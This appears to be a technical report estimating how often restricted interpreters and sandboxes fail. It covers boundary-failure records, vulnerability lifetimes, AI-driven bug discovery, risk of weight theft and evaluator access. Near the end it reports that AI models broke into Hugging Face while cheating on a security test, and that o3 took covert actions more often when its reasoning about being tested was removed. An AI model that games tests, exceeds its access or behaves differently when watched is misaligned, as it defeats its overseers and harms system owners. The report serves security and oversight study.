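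All three companies fixed the problems. Replicate did so soon after Wiz's report in January 2024, and Wiz said no customer data had been compromised. SAP finished its repair in May 2024 after an incomplete first attempt. Hugging Face continued to accept pickle files because many researchers still use them, but it scans them and promotes a safer format that holds only tensors.

Running customers' code was part of the service, so Wiz did not need a flaw in a tensor operation or an interpreter for any of this. The failures were in the shared queues, stored passwords and network rules around that code. They are evidence of what an attacker might find after escaping from a restricted interpreter, but not of how often such interpreters fail. Security companies also seldom publish tests in which they find nothing, so three successes are weak evidence of what share of AI hosts have similar problems.

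Containers that use graphics processors often depend on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects them to those processors and runs with high privileges. In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the toolkit, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that could give a malicious container access to the host's files. The toolkit checked something and then used it later, by which time it could have changed. That fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in February 2025. In July 2025 it fixed a separate flaw, also rated 9.0, in how the toolkit prepares a container to start.

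An attacker needed control over a container's contents to exploit these flaws. A restricted language has an advantage here, because a service that builds its own containers and accepts only lists of tensor operations would not give outsiders that control. But the model's weights are normally inside the container, so the container would not protect them from an attacker who compromised an interpreter running alongside the model.

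## Whether smaller and simpler designs fail less often

Most of the systems described so far are simple in some way, and nearly all have had boundary failures. That does not refute the simplicity claim, because simple systems may still fail less often than complicated ones, and few of these are as simple as they could be.

Leaving an operation off the whitelist removes the code that would have performed it, along with any flaws in that code and any unexpected ways it could interact with other operations. NNsight's 217 original operations can form about 480 billion five-step sequences, whereas 20 operations can form only 3.2 million, few enough for a computer to test every one with a range of inputs.

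A small design is also much easier to prove correct. The effort of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an overview of a very small operating system kernel. Halving the specification therefore cuts the effort to a quarter. If a specification of size n splits into k equal parts that developers can verify separately, the effort falls from n² to

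k × (n/k)² = n²/k.

Heiser calls this saving highly optimistic, because the separate specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. But a list of tensor operations is probably easier to split than a kernel, since a proof about addition doesn't have to cover multiplication.

### Four kinds of simplicity

People call a system simple for at least four different reasons.

| What is small | Example | Where flaws can remain |
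|---|---|---|
| The language | WebAssembly's original instructions | The compiler or interpreter |
| The implementation | Native Client's validator | The small program itself, and whatever it relies on |
| The interface to the host | gVisor's 55 types of system call | The host's code behind the interface |
| The list of permitted operations | NNsight's original whitelist | The library that carries out the operations |

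A small language does not guarantee a small implementation. WebAssembly has few instructions, but its main runtimes have over 100,000 lines of code each. Conversely, Google's Native Client used a tiny program to check a very large language, made up of most of the instructions of an ordinary PC processor.

Implementation size should matter more, since the flaws are in the code. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines. By that rule, the eBPF verifier's roughly 22,000 lines would contain 22 to 66 bugs. But the rule covers all bugs, not only boundary failures.

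Size also predicts little when the projects differ in other ways. Wasmtime has more than four times as much code as the eBPF verifier, but its rate of boundary failures from 2021 to 2025 was slightly lower than the verifier's rough rate. Heiser reports about 10 critical exploits a year for Linux. A microkernel leaves most services to ordinary programs and is about a thousandth the size of the Linux kernel, so it would have about one critical flaw a century if such flaws were proportional to size. Yet three commercial systems built on microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have all had critical vulnerabilities, though some may have been outside the kernel.

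### Native Client's 600-statement validator

Native Client is a good public test of a very small verifier. Google built it to let web pages run machine code for x86 processors, the type in most PCs, at close to full speed. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a validator that examined each program before it ran and rejected any that contained a forbidden instruction, such as a direct request to the operating system.

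x86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can mean something different if the processor starts reading in the middle of an instruction. A validator could approve one set of instructions while the processor ran another. Native Client prevented this by dividing programs into 32-byte blocks and letting no instruction cross from one block into the next. Before jumping to an address it had calculated, a program had to round the address down to a multiple of 32, so 1,000 became 992. Every jump then led to an instruction that the validator had examined. The processor itself kept reads and writes inside the program's memory, so the validator needed nothing like eBPF's range tracking.

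The validator had fewer than 600 statements of C, which its developers considered "small enough to permit thorough review and testing". They tested it on every valid x86 instruction, on random instructions and on altered programs. The tests exposed critical flaws at first, but by the time the paper came out, they had found none for some time.

In 2009 Google invited the public to attack Native Client, and more than 600 people took part. Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009) reports that the winning pair found 12 valid issues, including vulnerabilities in the validator and several cases of the system mistaking one type of data for another. It also reports that the second-placed team found three errors in how the system handled memory. Google's *Security Contest Archive* lists four issues for that team and 20 in total for the five winning teams. Not all 20 were complete escapes,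 because Google's rules also counted attacks that got past only one of Native Client's layers of defence.

Google did not say how many of the flaws were in the validator, but there were at least two. That is more than three per 1,000 statements, at or above the top of Heiser's range, even though the developers had already tested this code heavily. The comparison is rough because a statement can take several lines. The small size probably kept the total down, because few programs of 22,000 lines would have only a handful of flaws. But the validator was one of six parts that Yee and colleagues thought an attacker might target, and the contestants found flaws in other parts too.

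Google concluded that the contest had revealed no fundamental flaw in the design, and took this as evidence that Native Client could become safe enough for widespread use. Aitel (2009), of the security company Immunity, was more sceptical, and compared the announcement to an earlier review of a system for separating virtual machines, in which seven analysts found no "show-stopping flaws" in ten weeks. Greg Morrisett, a contest judge whose research Native Client built on, told The Register (2011) that security holes in the verifier were a particular worry, but by then considered the system "pretty robust".

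Researchers later wrote a new checker for Native Client and proved it correct. According to *Verified Software-Based Fault Isolation* (2013), the main challenge was describing the x86 processor mathematically. The checker was small, but its correctness depended on the details of a very complicated processor. Google has since announced the end of Native Client on everything except ChromeOS, so it has a shorter track record than eBPF or V8.

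### Compilers with and without proofs

C compilers provide a larger sample. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and checked whether the results differed, much as researchers later did with WebAssembly runtimes. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

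Their figures also indicate how much simpler machinery helps. They reported 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, but only 23 of these, or 8%, appeared with optimizations off. That is a much larger reduction than browsers get from turning off the JIT, which is about half. However, the researchers designed Csmith to find optimization bugs, so the true share of bugs that appear without optimizations is probably higher than 8%.

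One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its steps preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith still found wrong translations. Six came from the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from a mistake in the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one field. CompCert could therefore try to store −44,432 in a field whose lowest value is −32,768. The next tool in the chain reported an error.

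By early 2011 the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, after about six years of processor time. All the others had bugs in their optimizations. This is strong evidence that proofs prevent flaws, but weaker evidence that simplicity does, since CompCert is an optimizing compiler for a large part of C.

A sandbox that relies on an ordinary compiler may lose a safety check even if the compiler has no bugs. Yang and colleagues describe how Native Client's developers, while tidying some code, accidentally wrote a calculation whose result the C standard leaves undefined. This allowed the compiler to turn a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) describes bugs that Csmith also found in static analysers, which examine programs without running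 them, as the eBPF verifier does.

### Flaws at the edges of a proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each has to keep copies of data consistent across several computers, even if messages go missing or a computer fails. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others.

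| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A guarantee did not hold if the network duplicated a message |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

More than eight months of work uncovered no bugs in the protocols, the rules for keeping the copies consistent, although mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The 16 bugs were in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines of code. If those parts totaled 500 lines in each system, they would have had about 11 bugs per 1,000 lines, several times Heiser's rule of thumb. One of the 11 bugs in the connecting code let a client insert extra commands into a request, which is a boundary failure of sorts.

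A small interface isn't necessarily safe. The interface code in the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied was short, but its developers made wrong assumptions about the network, the disk and the form of clients' requests. Many of Wasmtime's recent flaws were likewise in host functions. Fonseca and colleagues point out that they studied only three systems, all prototypes, and found few bugs, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

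The specification or the proof can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three such bugs in libcrux, a verified encryption library. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption method, and one was in a proof listed as complete in the library's documentation. The company was in a public dispute with the library's developers at the time, so it had a reason to present the findings unfavourably.

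### seL4, a small kernel with a proof

seL4 combines a small implementation with an unusually thorough proof. It is a microkernel, so it manages memory, processor time and communication between programs, but has no file system, network software or device drivers. At the time of the first proof, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, according to *seL4*, a paper by its developers. Heiser puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines in 2026.

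The main proof for seL4 shows that its C code does what the specification requires. Other proofs show that seL4 can prevent programs from reading or changing each other's data. On some processors, the developers also prove that the machine code matches the C code, so they don't have to trust the compiler. The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of C. The developers list classes of error that the proofs rule out, including writing past the end of a buffer.

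seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several assumptions behind the guarantee. The hardware must work correctly, and so must about 340 lines of assembly language (on Arm processors), 1,200 lines that start the system, and the code that manages the processor's caches. The proofs do not cover leaks through timing, and Heiser notes that they apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core.

The seL4 proofs also assume that no device with direct access to memory will misbehave. Graphics processors have such access, so a lab that ran a model on seL4 would need a verified driver for them, or separate hardware to limit which memory they can reach. That would be a large project in itself.

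The release notes seL4 (2024), seL4 (2025) and seL4 (2026) describe these security flaws, among others:

| Fixed | Effect of the flaw | In a verified configuration? | Boundary failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Crash on Arm systems with several cores and virtual machines | No | No |
| November 2025 | Crash on x86 systems with virtual machines | No | No |
| July 2026 | Crash during cache management on 32-bit Arm | Yes | No |
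| July 2026 | A virtual machine and the program managing it could together run code in the kernel | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | One thread could overwrite another's value in a processor register | Yes | Yes, but minor |

Neither of the flaws in seL4's verified configurations contradicted the proofs. One was in cache management and the other in switching between threads, both of which the proofs assume to be correct. The most serious flaw, which allowed an escape from a virtual machine, was in x86 code that no proof covered, and it remained there for three major versions. The same developers wrote the verified and unverified code in the same style, so the difference in their flaws is probably due more to the proofs than to seL4's small size. Size still matters, because this kind of proof would have taken too much work for a kernel as large as Linux.

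Proofs are probably getting easier to produce. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model that could prove about 52% of 660 theorems from seL4, compared with 27% in earlier attempts. Much stronger models are now available. If proofs took less work, developers could verify more of their code, but someone would still have to decide what the specification should require and check the assumptions about hardware.

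### Whether the comparison is fair

A defender of a short whitelist could object that eBPF, JIT compilers and hypervisors are the wrong systems to compare it with, because they are large and their developers accepted a lot of complexity to make them fast. An interpreter for a list of tensor operations can be fast enough even if it checks every shape and index as it runs, so it needs neither range tracking nor a JIT compiler.

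The evidence partly supports this objection. Turning off the JIT would avoid about half of V8's exploited flaws. Qubes avoided between a half and two-thirds of Xen's boundary failures by using fewer features. In eBPF, the verifier and the JIT compiler account for only about a quarter of recorded defects, so most would remain without them. Simplifying a system makes a real difference, but it leaves a large share of the flaws in all three cases. However, none of the three was redesigned from the start around a short list of operations, and such a design might do better.

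The main reply is that even a small interpreter relies on a large body of code beneath it. A whitelist of 20 operations may need only a small interpreter, but a large tensor library tuned for speed still runs every request. TensorFlow's developers have published hundreds of security advisories for this kind of code.

This reply is convincing for a list as long as NNsight's, but less so for one limited to addition, multiplication and selecting parts of an array. The shorter list would leave out the specialised operations that had many of TensorFlow's flaws. Nobody seems to have published a long record of attacks on a service that offers only a few common tensor operations, so there is no direct evidence of how often such a service would fail. The objection is therefore strong for the interpreter but unproven for the library beneath it.

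Another reply is that short lists tend to grow. The eBPF verifier, WebAssembly and the language that NNsight accepts have all grown considerably. These are only three cases, and widely used projects are the most likely to grow, but the developers of all three were responding to what users wanted to do.

seL4 shows that growth is avoidable. It has grown by well under half since the first proof, because its developers keep out anything that an ordinary program could do instead. When they add a major feature, the proof can lag years behind. seL4's website describes the recent proof of a configuration for real-time systems, on one type of processor, as "years in the making".

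This discipline has made seL4 hard to use. According to Heiser, this has clearly held back adoption, and most successful deployments involved either close work with seL4's creators or companies that had hired several graduates of the creators' university. A lab could keep its whitelist just as short, but researchers who needed a missing operation would have to wait for it or run their experiments elsewhere.

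## What failure rate to expect

The records of eBPF, browsers, WebAssembly and hypervisors cover different periods and count different kinds of flaw, so their average would have no clear meaning. The table lists them separately and adds RestrictedPython and TensorFlow, which are closer to a research service. A blank cell means no reliable count exists.

| System | Period | Boundary failures | Rate a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Known use by attackers | Main reason for doubt |
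|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | End of 2014 to 2023 | At least 29 verifier flaws | About 3 | 95% | Little recorded | Some were not boundary failures |
| V8 | January to 10 November 2026 | 4 | 4.7 | 99% | All 4 | Includes only flaws that attackers used and somebody noticed |
| Wasmtime | 2021–2025 | 11 | 2.2 | 89% | | At least seven more flaws were there, but nobody had found them |
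| Wasmtime | January to 20 November 2026 | At least 15 | About 17 | Over 99% | None known for the October compiler flaws | AI tools uncovered a backlog |
| Xen | 2016–2017 | At most 39 | At most 20 | | | Includes flaws whose effects stay inside one guest |
| Xen | January to July 2026 | At least 8 | About 14 | Over 99% | | Short period, some uncertain cases |
| Xen as Qubes uses it | January 2025 to July 2026 | At most 3 | At most 1.9 | At most 85% | | Very few cases |
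| KVM | 2016–2017 | At most 6 | At most 3 | | | Probably omits many QEMU flaws |
| VMware ESXi | | | | | 3 flaws by March 2025 | Source code is not public |
| RestrictedPython | 2021–2025 | 5 | 1 | 63% | | Few people look for flaws |
| TensorFlow operations | 2020–2023 | | | | | About 400 advisories, probably mostly for crashes |

RestrictedPython, Wasmtime and the eBPF verifier each had between one and about three failures a year before 2026, despite their very different designs. Wasmtime's rate then rose about eightfold. Its code can't have become eight times worse in a year, so a forecast depends on how long flaws stay hidden and how hard people look for them.

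### How long flaws stay hidden

A flaw's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated lifetimes for more than 5,000 CVEs in 11 open-source projects by tracing each fix back through the project's history. The average lifetime was about 4.1 years overall, 2.1 years in Chromium, 4.7 in the Linux kernel and 4.8 in QEMU.

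The lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve, so the share of flaws still hidden after t years is about exp(−t/4.1). Half are still hidden after nearly three years, and 30% after five. Under this curve, a flaw that has survived ten years is as likely to be found in the next year as one that has survived one year, so a program's age is little reassurance about the flaws that remain in it.

If developers introduce flaws about as fast as people find them, then

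hidden flaws = flaws found per year × average lifetime in years.

For Wasmtime before 2026, the formula gives 2.2 × 4.1, or about nine hidden boundary failures at any time. The project disclosed at least 15 in 2026. Some of those may have been new, but the estimate of nine was roughly right, though probably too low. The formula also leaves out flaws nobody ever finds.

Ordinary bugs seem to be found sooner than security flaws. Qu (2026) traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs of every kind in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average, or 1.1 years for eBPF. Kernel flaws with CVEs lasted 4.7 years in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. One likely reason is that users notice a crash but rarely notice a missing check. In Qu's data, bugs in which a number outgrew its storage space lasted 3.9 years on average, and those that depend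 on the exact timing of two events lasted 5.1. Both kinds have caused boundary failures in sandboxes. These averages are rough, because only about 28% of kernel fixes name the change that caused the problem, and a bug introduced in 2024 can't yet have a long lifetime.

Flaws that attackers found privately used to stay secret even longer. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 exploits that one group collected between 2002 and 2016 for flaws with no public fix. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter stayed hidden for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Over a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the collection. That figure excludes rivals who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Once the group had a usable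 flaw, it typically needed only 22 days to write a working exploit.

### How AI tools have changed the search

The RAND figures come from a time when two people seldom found the same flaw. According to Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the newer reports were correct. Every day, the list also received reports of the same bug from different people, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told developers in May that if they find a bug with AI, someone else probably has too, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

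The most detailed account of such a search is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla's early experiments asked language models to read code and point out flaws, which produced too many false alarms to be useful. The newer system also has the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, so it can drop the ones it can't reproduce. Mozilla reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Two bugs on the sample list Mozilla released were 15 and 20 years old.

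The CVE count for Firefox rose much less than the number of fixes. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, so the release that fixed all 271 bugs had only 41 CVE entries, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). AI tools can also overstate what they find. In November 2026 an Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers agreed with five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Even so, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year.

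The rise extends well beyond a few projects. Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organisations and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The previous monthly record was about 490. More people were looking for bugs, which probably explains part of the increase. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports about 500 vulnerabilities for Linux version 6.9 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. The kernel project began assigning its own CVEs in early 2024, before version 6.9 was released, so that change can't explain this increase.

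So far, the number of flaws found has risen much faster than the number that attackers are known to use, though some attacks from 2026 may still come to light. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days across all software in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. By early November 2026, Chrome's count of exploited zero-days had only matched its total for the whole of 2025. *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a single Chrome release that September fixed 230 vulnerabilities.

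### More discoveries now, perhaps fewer flaws later

In a simple model, a better search can at first raise the number of flaws found and later reduce the number still hidden. Suppose developers introduce n flaws a year and people find each hidden flaw at a rate of h a year. The number of hidden flaws, S, then changes by n − hS a year and eventually settles at n/h.

Let n be 2. Before the new tools, a flaw lasts four years on average, so h is 1/4 and the program has eight hidden flaws. The tools then cut the average lifetime to one year, so h becomes 1.

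| Period | Hidden at the start of the year | Found during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 8 | 2 |
| First year with them | 8 | 5.8 |
| Second year | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Third year | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Long run | 2 | 2 |

The yearly count returns to its original level, even though the program now has a quarter as many hidden flaws. A count of two a year could therefore come from either program, and only the age of the flaws would show which was safer.

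The decline may not come when expected. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the same surge and fall after fuzzing became common around 2016, but they found no sign of it in the lifetimes of Linux flaws. In October 2026, curl's developers were preparing a release with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If AI also lets developers write code faster, n could rise, and doubling n would double the number of hidden flaws in the long run.

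Some evidence suggests that mature software can improve. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) concluded that the OpenBSD operating system and the Firefox browser had become less vulnerable over the years, although their developers were not necessarily writing more secure code. Developers can also remove flaws without finding them. In 2026 the kernel's maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers that had produced dozens of CVEs, according to TechSpot (2026).

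*Hardening Firefox With Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Mozilla's Bobby Holley, who argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win". That is plausible for Firefox, where more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A small project may not be able to fix flaws as fast as AI tools find them. The curl team had yet to fix eleven of the bugs from the November reports when Stenberg described those reports.

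During this period, whoever searches for flaws first and can act on the results has the advantage. Attackers can also run public models on open-source code, and each published fix shows them a flaw that remains in copies users haven't updated. A hosted service is in a better position than a browser because its operator can immediately update the only copy. An AI lab may also have stronger models than outsiders, but that helps only if it searches its own interpreter for flaws before giving users access, and only until outsiders have similar models.

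### A range for a new interpreter

If a lab builds a restricted interpreter for tensor operations, like NNsight's original server, the records of RestrictedPython, Wasmtime before 2026 and the eBPF verifier suggest a starting estimate of one to three boundary failures a year. The rates for Xen and V8 are less suitable because those systems are much larger.

New code should raise the rate. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code is younger on average than code in general, which suggests that recent code has a disproportionate share of flaws. Firecracker's early boundary failure, for example, was in a channel only a few months old. Multiplying the rate by 1 to 2 seems reasonable.

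A narrower language and no need for speed should lower the failure rate. Simpler configurations of V8 and Xen would avoid roughly half to two-thirds of the flaws. A design built around a short list from the start might do better than either, so the multiplier on the failure rate could be from 0.2 to 0.5.

The failure rate also depends on how hard people search for flaws. Valuable weights would attract people with good tools, and Wasmtime's rate rose about eightfold when such people looked closely, so the multiplier for search intensity runs from 1 to 8. A lack of outside scrutiny would lower the number of publicly reported flaws but not the number that exist. Limiting access to a few vetted users doesn't remove flaws either, but it makes it less likely that someone will exploit one.

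These multipliers are judgements, not measurements. If they all take their most favourable values, the rate is 0.2 failures a year, which gives an 18% chance of at least one in the first year. If they all take their least favourable values, the rate is 24 a year and a failure in the first year is practically certain. Using the geometric mean of each range, which suits multipliers, gives about 2.2 a year, or an 89% chance. This happens to match Wasmtime's rate before 2026 because the adjustments roughly cancel out.

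The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others in the middle.

| Assumption | Range | Chance of at least one failure in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 1 to 3 a year | 72% to 98% |
| New code | ×1 to ×2 | 79% to 95% |
| Narrow language, no need for speed | ×0.2 to ×0.5 | 75% to 97% |
| Intensity of the search | ×1 to ×8 | 54% to over 99% |

A lab could therefore reasonably expect a chance of failure between 50% and nearly 100%, depending mostly on how intensively people search for flaws. The estimate also depends on how much credit a narrow design gets. Someone who considers eBPF, browsers and hypervisors unfair comparisons might use a multiplier of 0.02 for the design instead of 0.2, which would lower the chance to 13% if the other estimates kept their middle values. No public record of a comparable service supports or rules out a figure that low.

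### From a flaw to a loss

A flaw in the interpreter does not by itself cost the lab anything. For a theft of the weights through such a flaw,

P(loss) = P(flaw present) × P(someone with access finds and uses it) × P(remaining layers fail),

where P means probability. Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real service.

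We assume a 90% chance that the interpreter contains a flaw. This can be higher than the chance that someone finds one in a given year, because flaws last for years. If flaws are found at the middle rate of 2.2 a year and last 2.1 years, the average in Chromium, the interpreter would contain between four and five hidden flaws on average. At the most favourable rate of 0.2 a year, the chance that it contains any would be about 34%.

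The second factor depends on how many people have access. If each user has a 0.1% chance in a year of finding and using a flaw, or of losing their account to someone who does, the chance of at least one such incident is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, with 50 users and about 63% with 1,000. Limiting access to a few vetted researchers therefore greatly reduces the risk, provided that vetting works.

Vetting researchers does not cover the AI systems that may write their code. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had together broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

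Official ratings are also a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Google rated one of the V8 flaws exploited in September 2026 as only medium severity (The News International, *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users*, 2026) and had paid $1,000 for the report of another (Help Net Security, *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*, 2026).

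For the third factor, suppose two more layers stand between the interpreter and the theft, such as a process sandbox and a limit on outgoing data. Each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and the chance of loss is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00045,

or about 1 in 2,200 a year.

But the layers may share a cause of failure, such as a flaw in the kernel beneath both of them or an administrator's mistake in setting them up. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a problem that defeats both at once. For each layer still to fail 10% of the time overall, its chance of failing when there is no shared problem must be about 5.3%. The chance that both fail is then

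0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

more than five times as high as before. Testing the layers separately wouldn't reveal this, because each still fails 10% of the time.

The attacker's skill is another shared cause of failure, because someone who can break the interpreter is probably better than the average attacker at breaking the other layers too. The last row below shows the result if such a person gets past both other layers half the time.

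| How the remaining layers fail | Chance that both fail | Chance of loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 1 in 2,200 |
| With a 5% chance of a shared problem | 5.3% | 1 in 420 |
| Half the time, against an attacker who has broken the interpreter | 50% | 1 in 44 |

Over five years, the chance of losing the weights is about 0.2% in the top row and about 11% in the bottom row, a roughly fiftyfold difference, although the interpreter and its users are the same.

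Mozilla's experience suggests that well-designed layers help. As with Chrome, one serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. Mozilla had locked down some basic objects in the more privileged part of the browser after researchers used them to escape, and according to its logs, the AI models repeatedly tried that route and failed. But in the same search, the models found an error in the JIT compiler, several ways out of the restricted process and a gap in a separate sandbox for outside libraries. An attacker with one good tool can use it to search every layer, so a lab should not treat the layers as independent unless it has a specific reason to.

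## What a lab can do with the estimate

A lab that expects someone to escape its interpreter within a year can still decide who uses the service, which model it runs, what else is on the same machine and how much data may leave. In the earlier illustration, the chance of losing the weights varied about fiftyfold depending on how the outer layers failed. So far, the leading labs have relied mainly on choosing who gets access.

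### What outsiders can do with frontier models in late 2026

No leading lab has announced a service that lets outside researchers run their own computations on the internals of its proprietary models. Black-box access is still typical of outside evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Evaluators who get more than that mostly get additional material to read. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before its answer).

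In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the labs began giving independent evaluators internal access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that Anthropic had given METR this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

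OpenAI gives Transluce's staff narrower access than an employee has. Under the terms listed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI approves each person beforehand. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and they can't publish results about internal-only models.

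Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to allow a definite finding. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

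Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI comes closest to the subject of this report. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its researchers will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Outsiders will therefore run computations on a proprietary model's internals, but they belong to one hand-picked company. In Google's August 2026 trial with PySyft, by contrast, the evaluators sent only prompts.

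A lab can reasonably supervise a few dozen people with vetting, contracts and company laptops. Those measures would be hard to extend to the hundreds of university researchers who might use a service like NDIF, so a lab that wanted those users would need a sandbox.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a common vocabulary for describing external evaluators' access to a model. They distinguish how much of the model the evaluator can access, how much the company discloses about it and how long the evaluator has, and combine these into three access levels.

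| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers, chains of thought, versions without safety training | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the topics left out of the training data | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tuning, sampling settings and output probabilities | Substantial, such as the methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
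| AL3 | White-box: also activations and gradients, and training with the evaluator's own formula for success | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

The last column refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but it doesn't specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues used their own judgment to match their levels to these three standards, based on public information from January 2026 about what companies had already provided. AL1 is the minimum they consider appropriate, and they warn that reaching best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. Companies had fallen short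 even of AL1's time requirement. For example, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

The taxonomy classes observing a model's activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access, so the activation-patching experiment with Megan Rapinoe and Shaquille O'Neal would need AL3. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model, so Goodfire's agreement may be the first public exception. They considered AL2 clearly feasible for labs, and reserved AL3 for large jumps in capability or for when privacy-preserving tools can support it reliably. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also recommends shared tiers and urges companies not to block safety-critical tests over security concerns.

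### What deeper access gains and what it risks

Black-box tests work poorly on a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, impossible to run with prompts alone, in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a task. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

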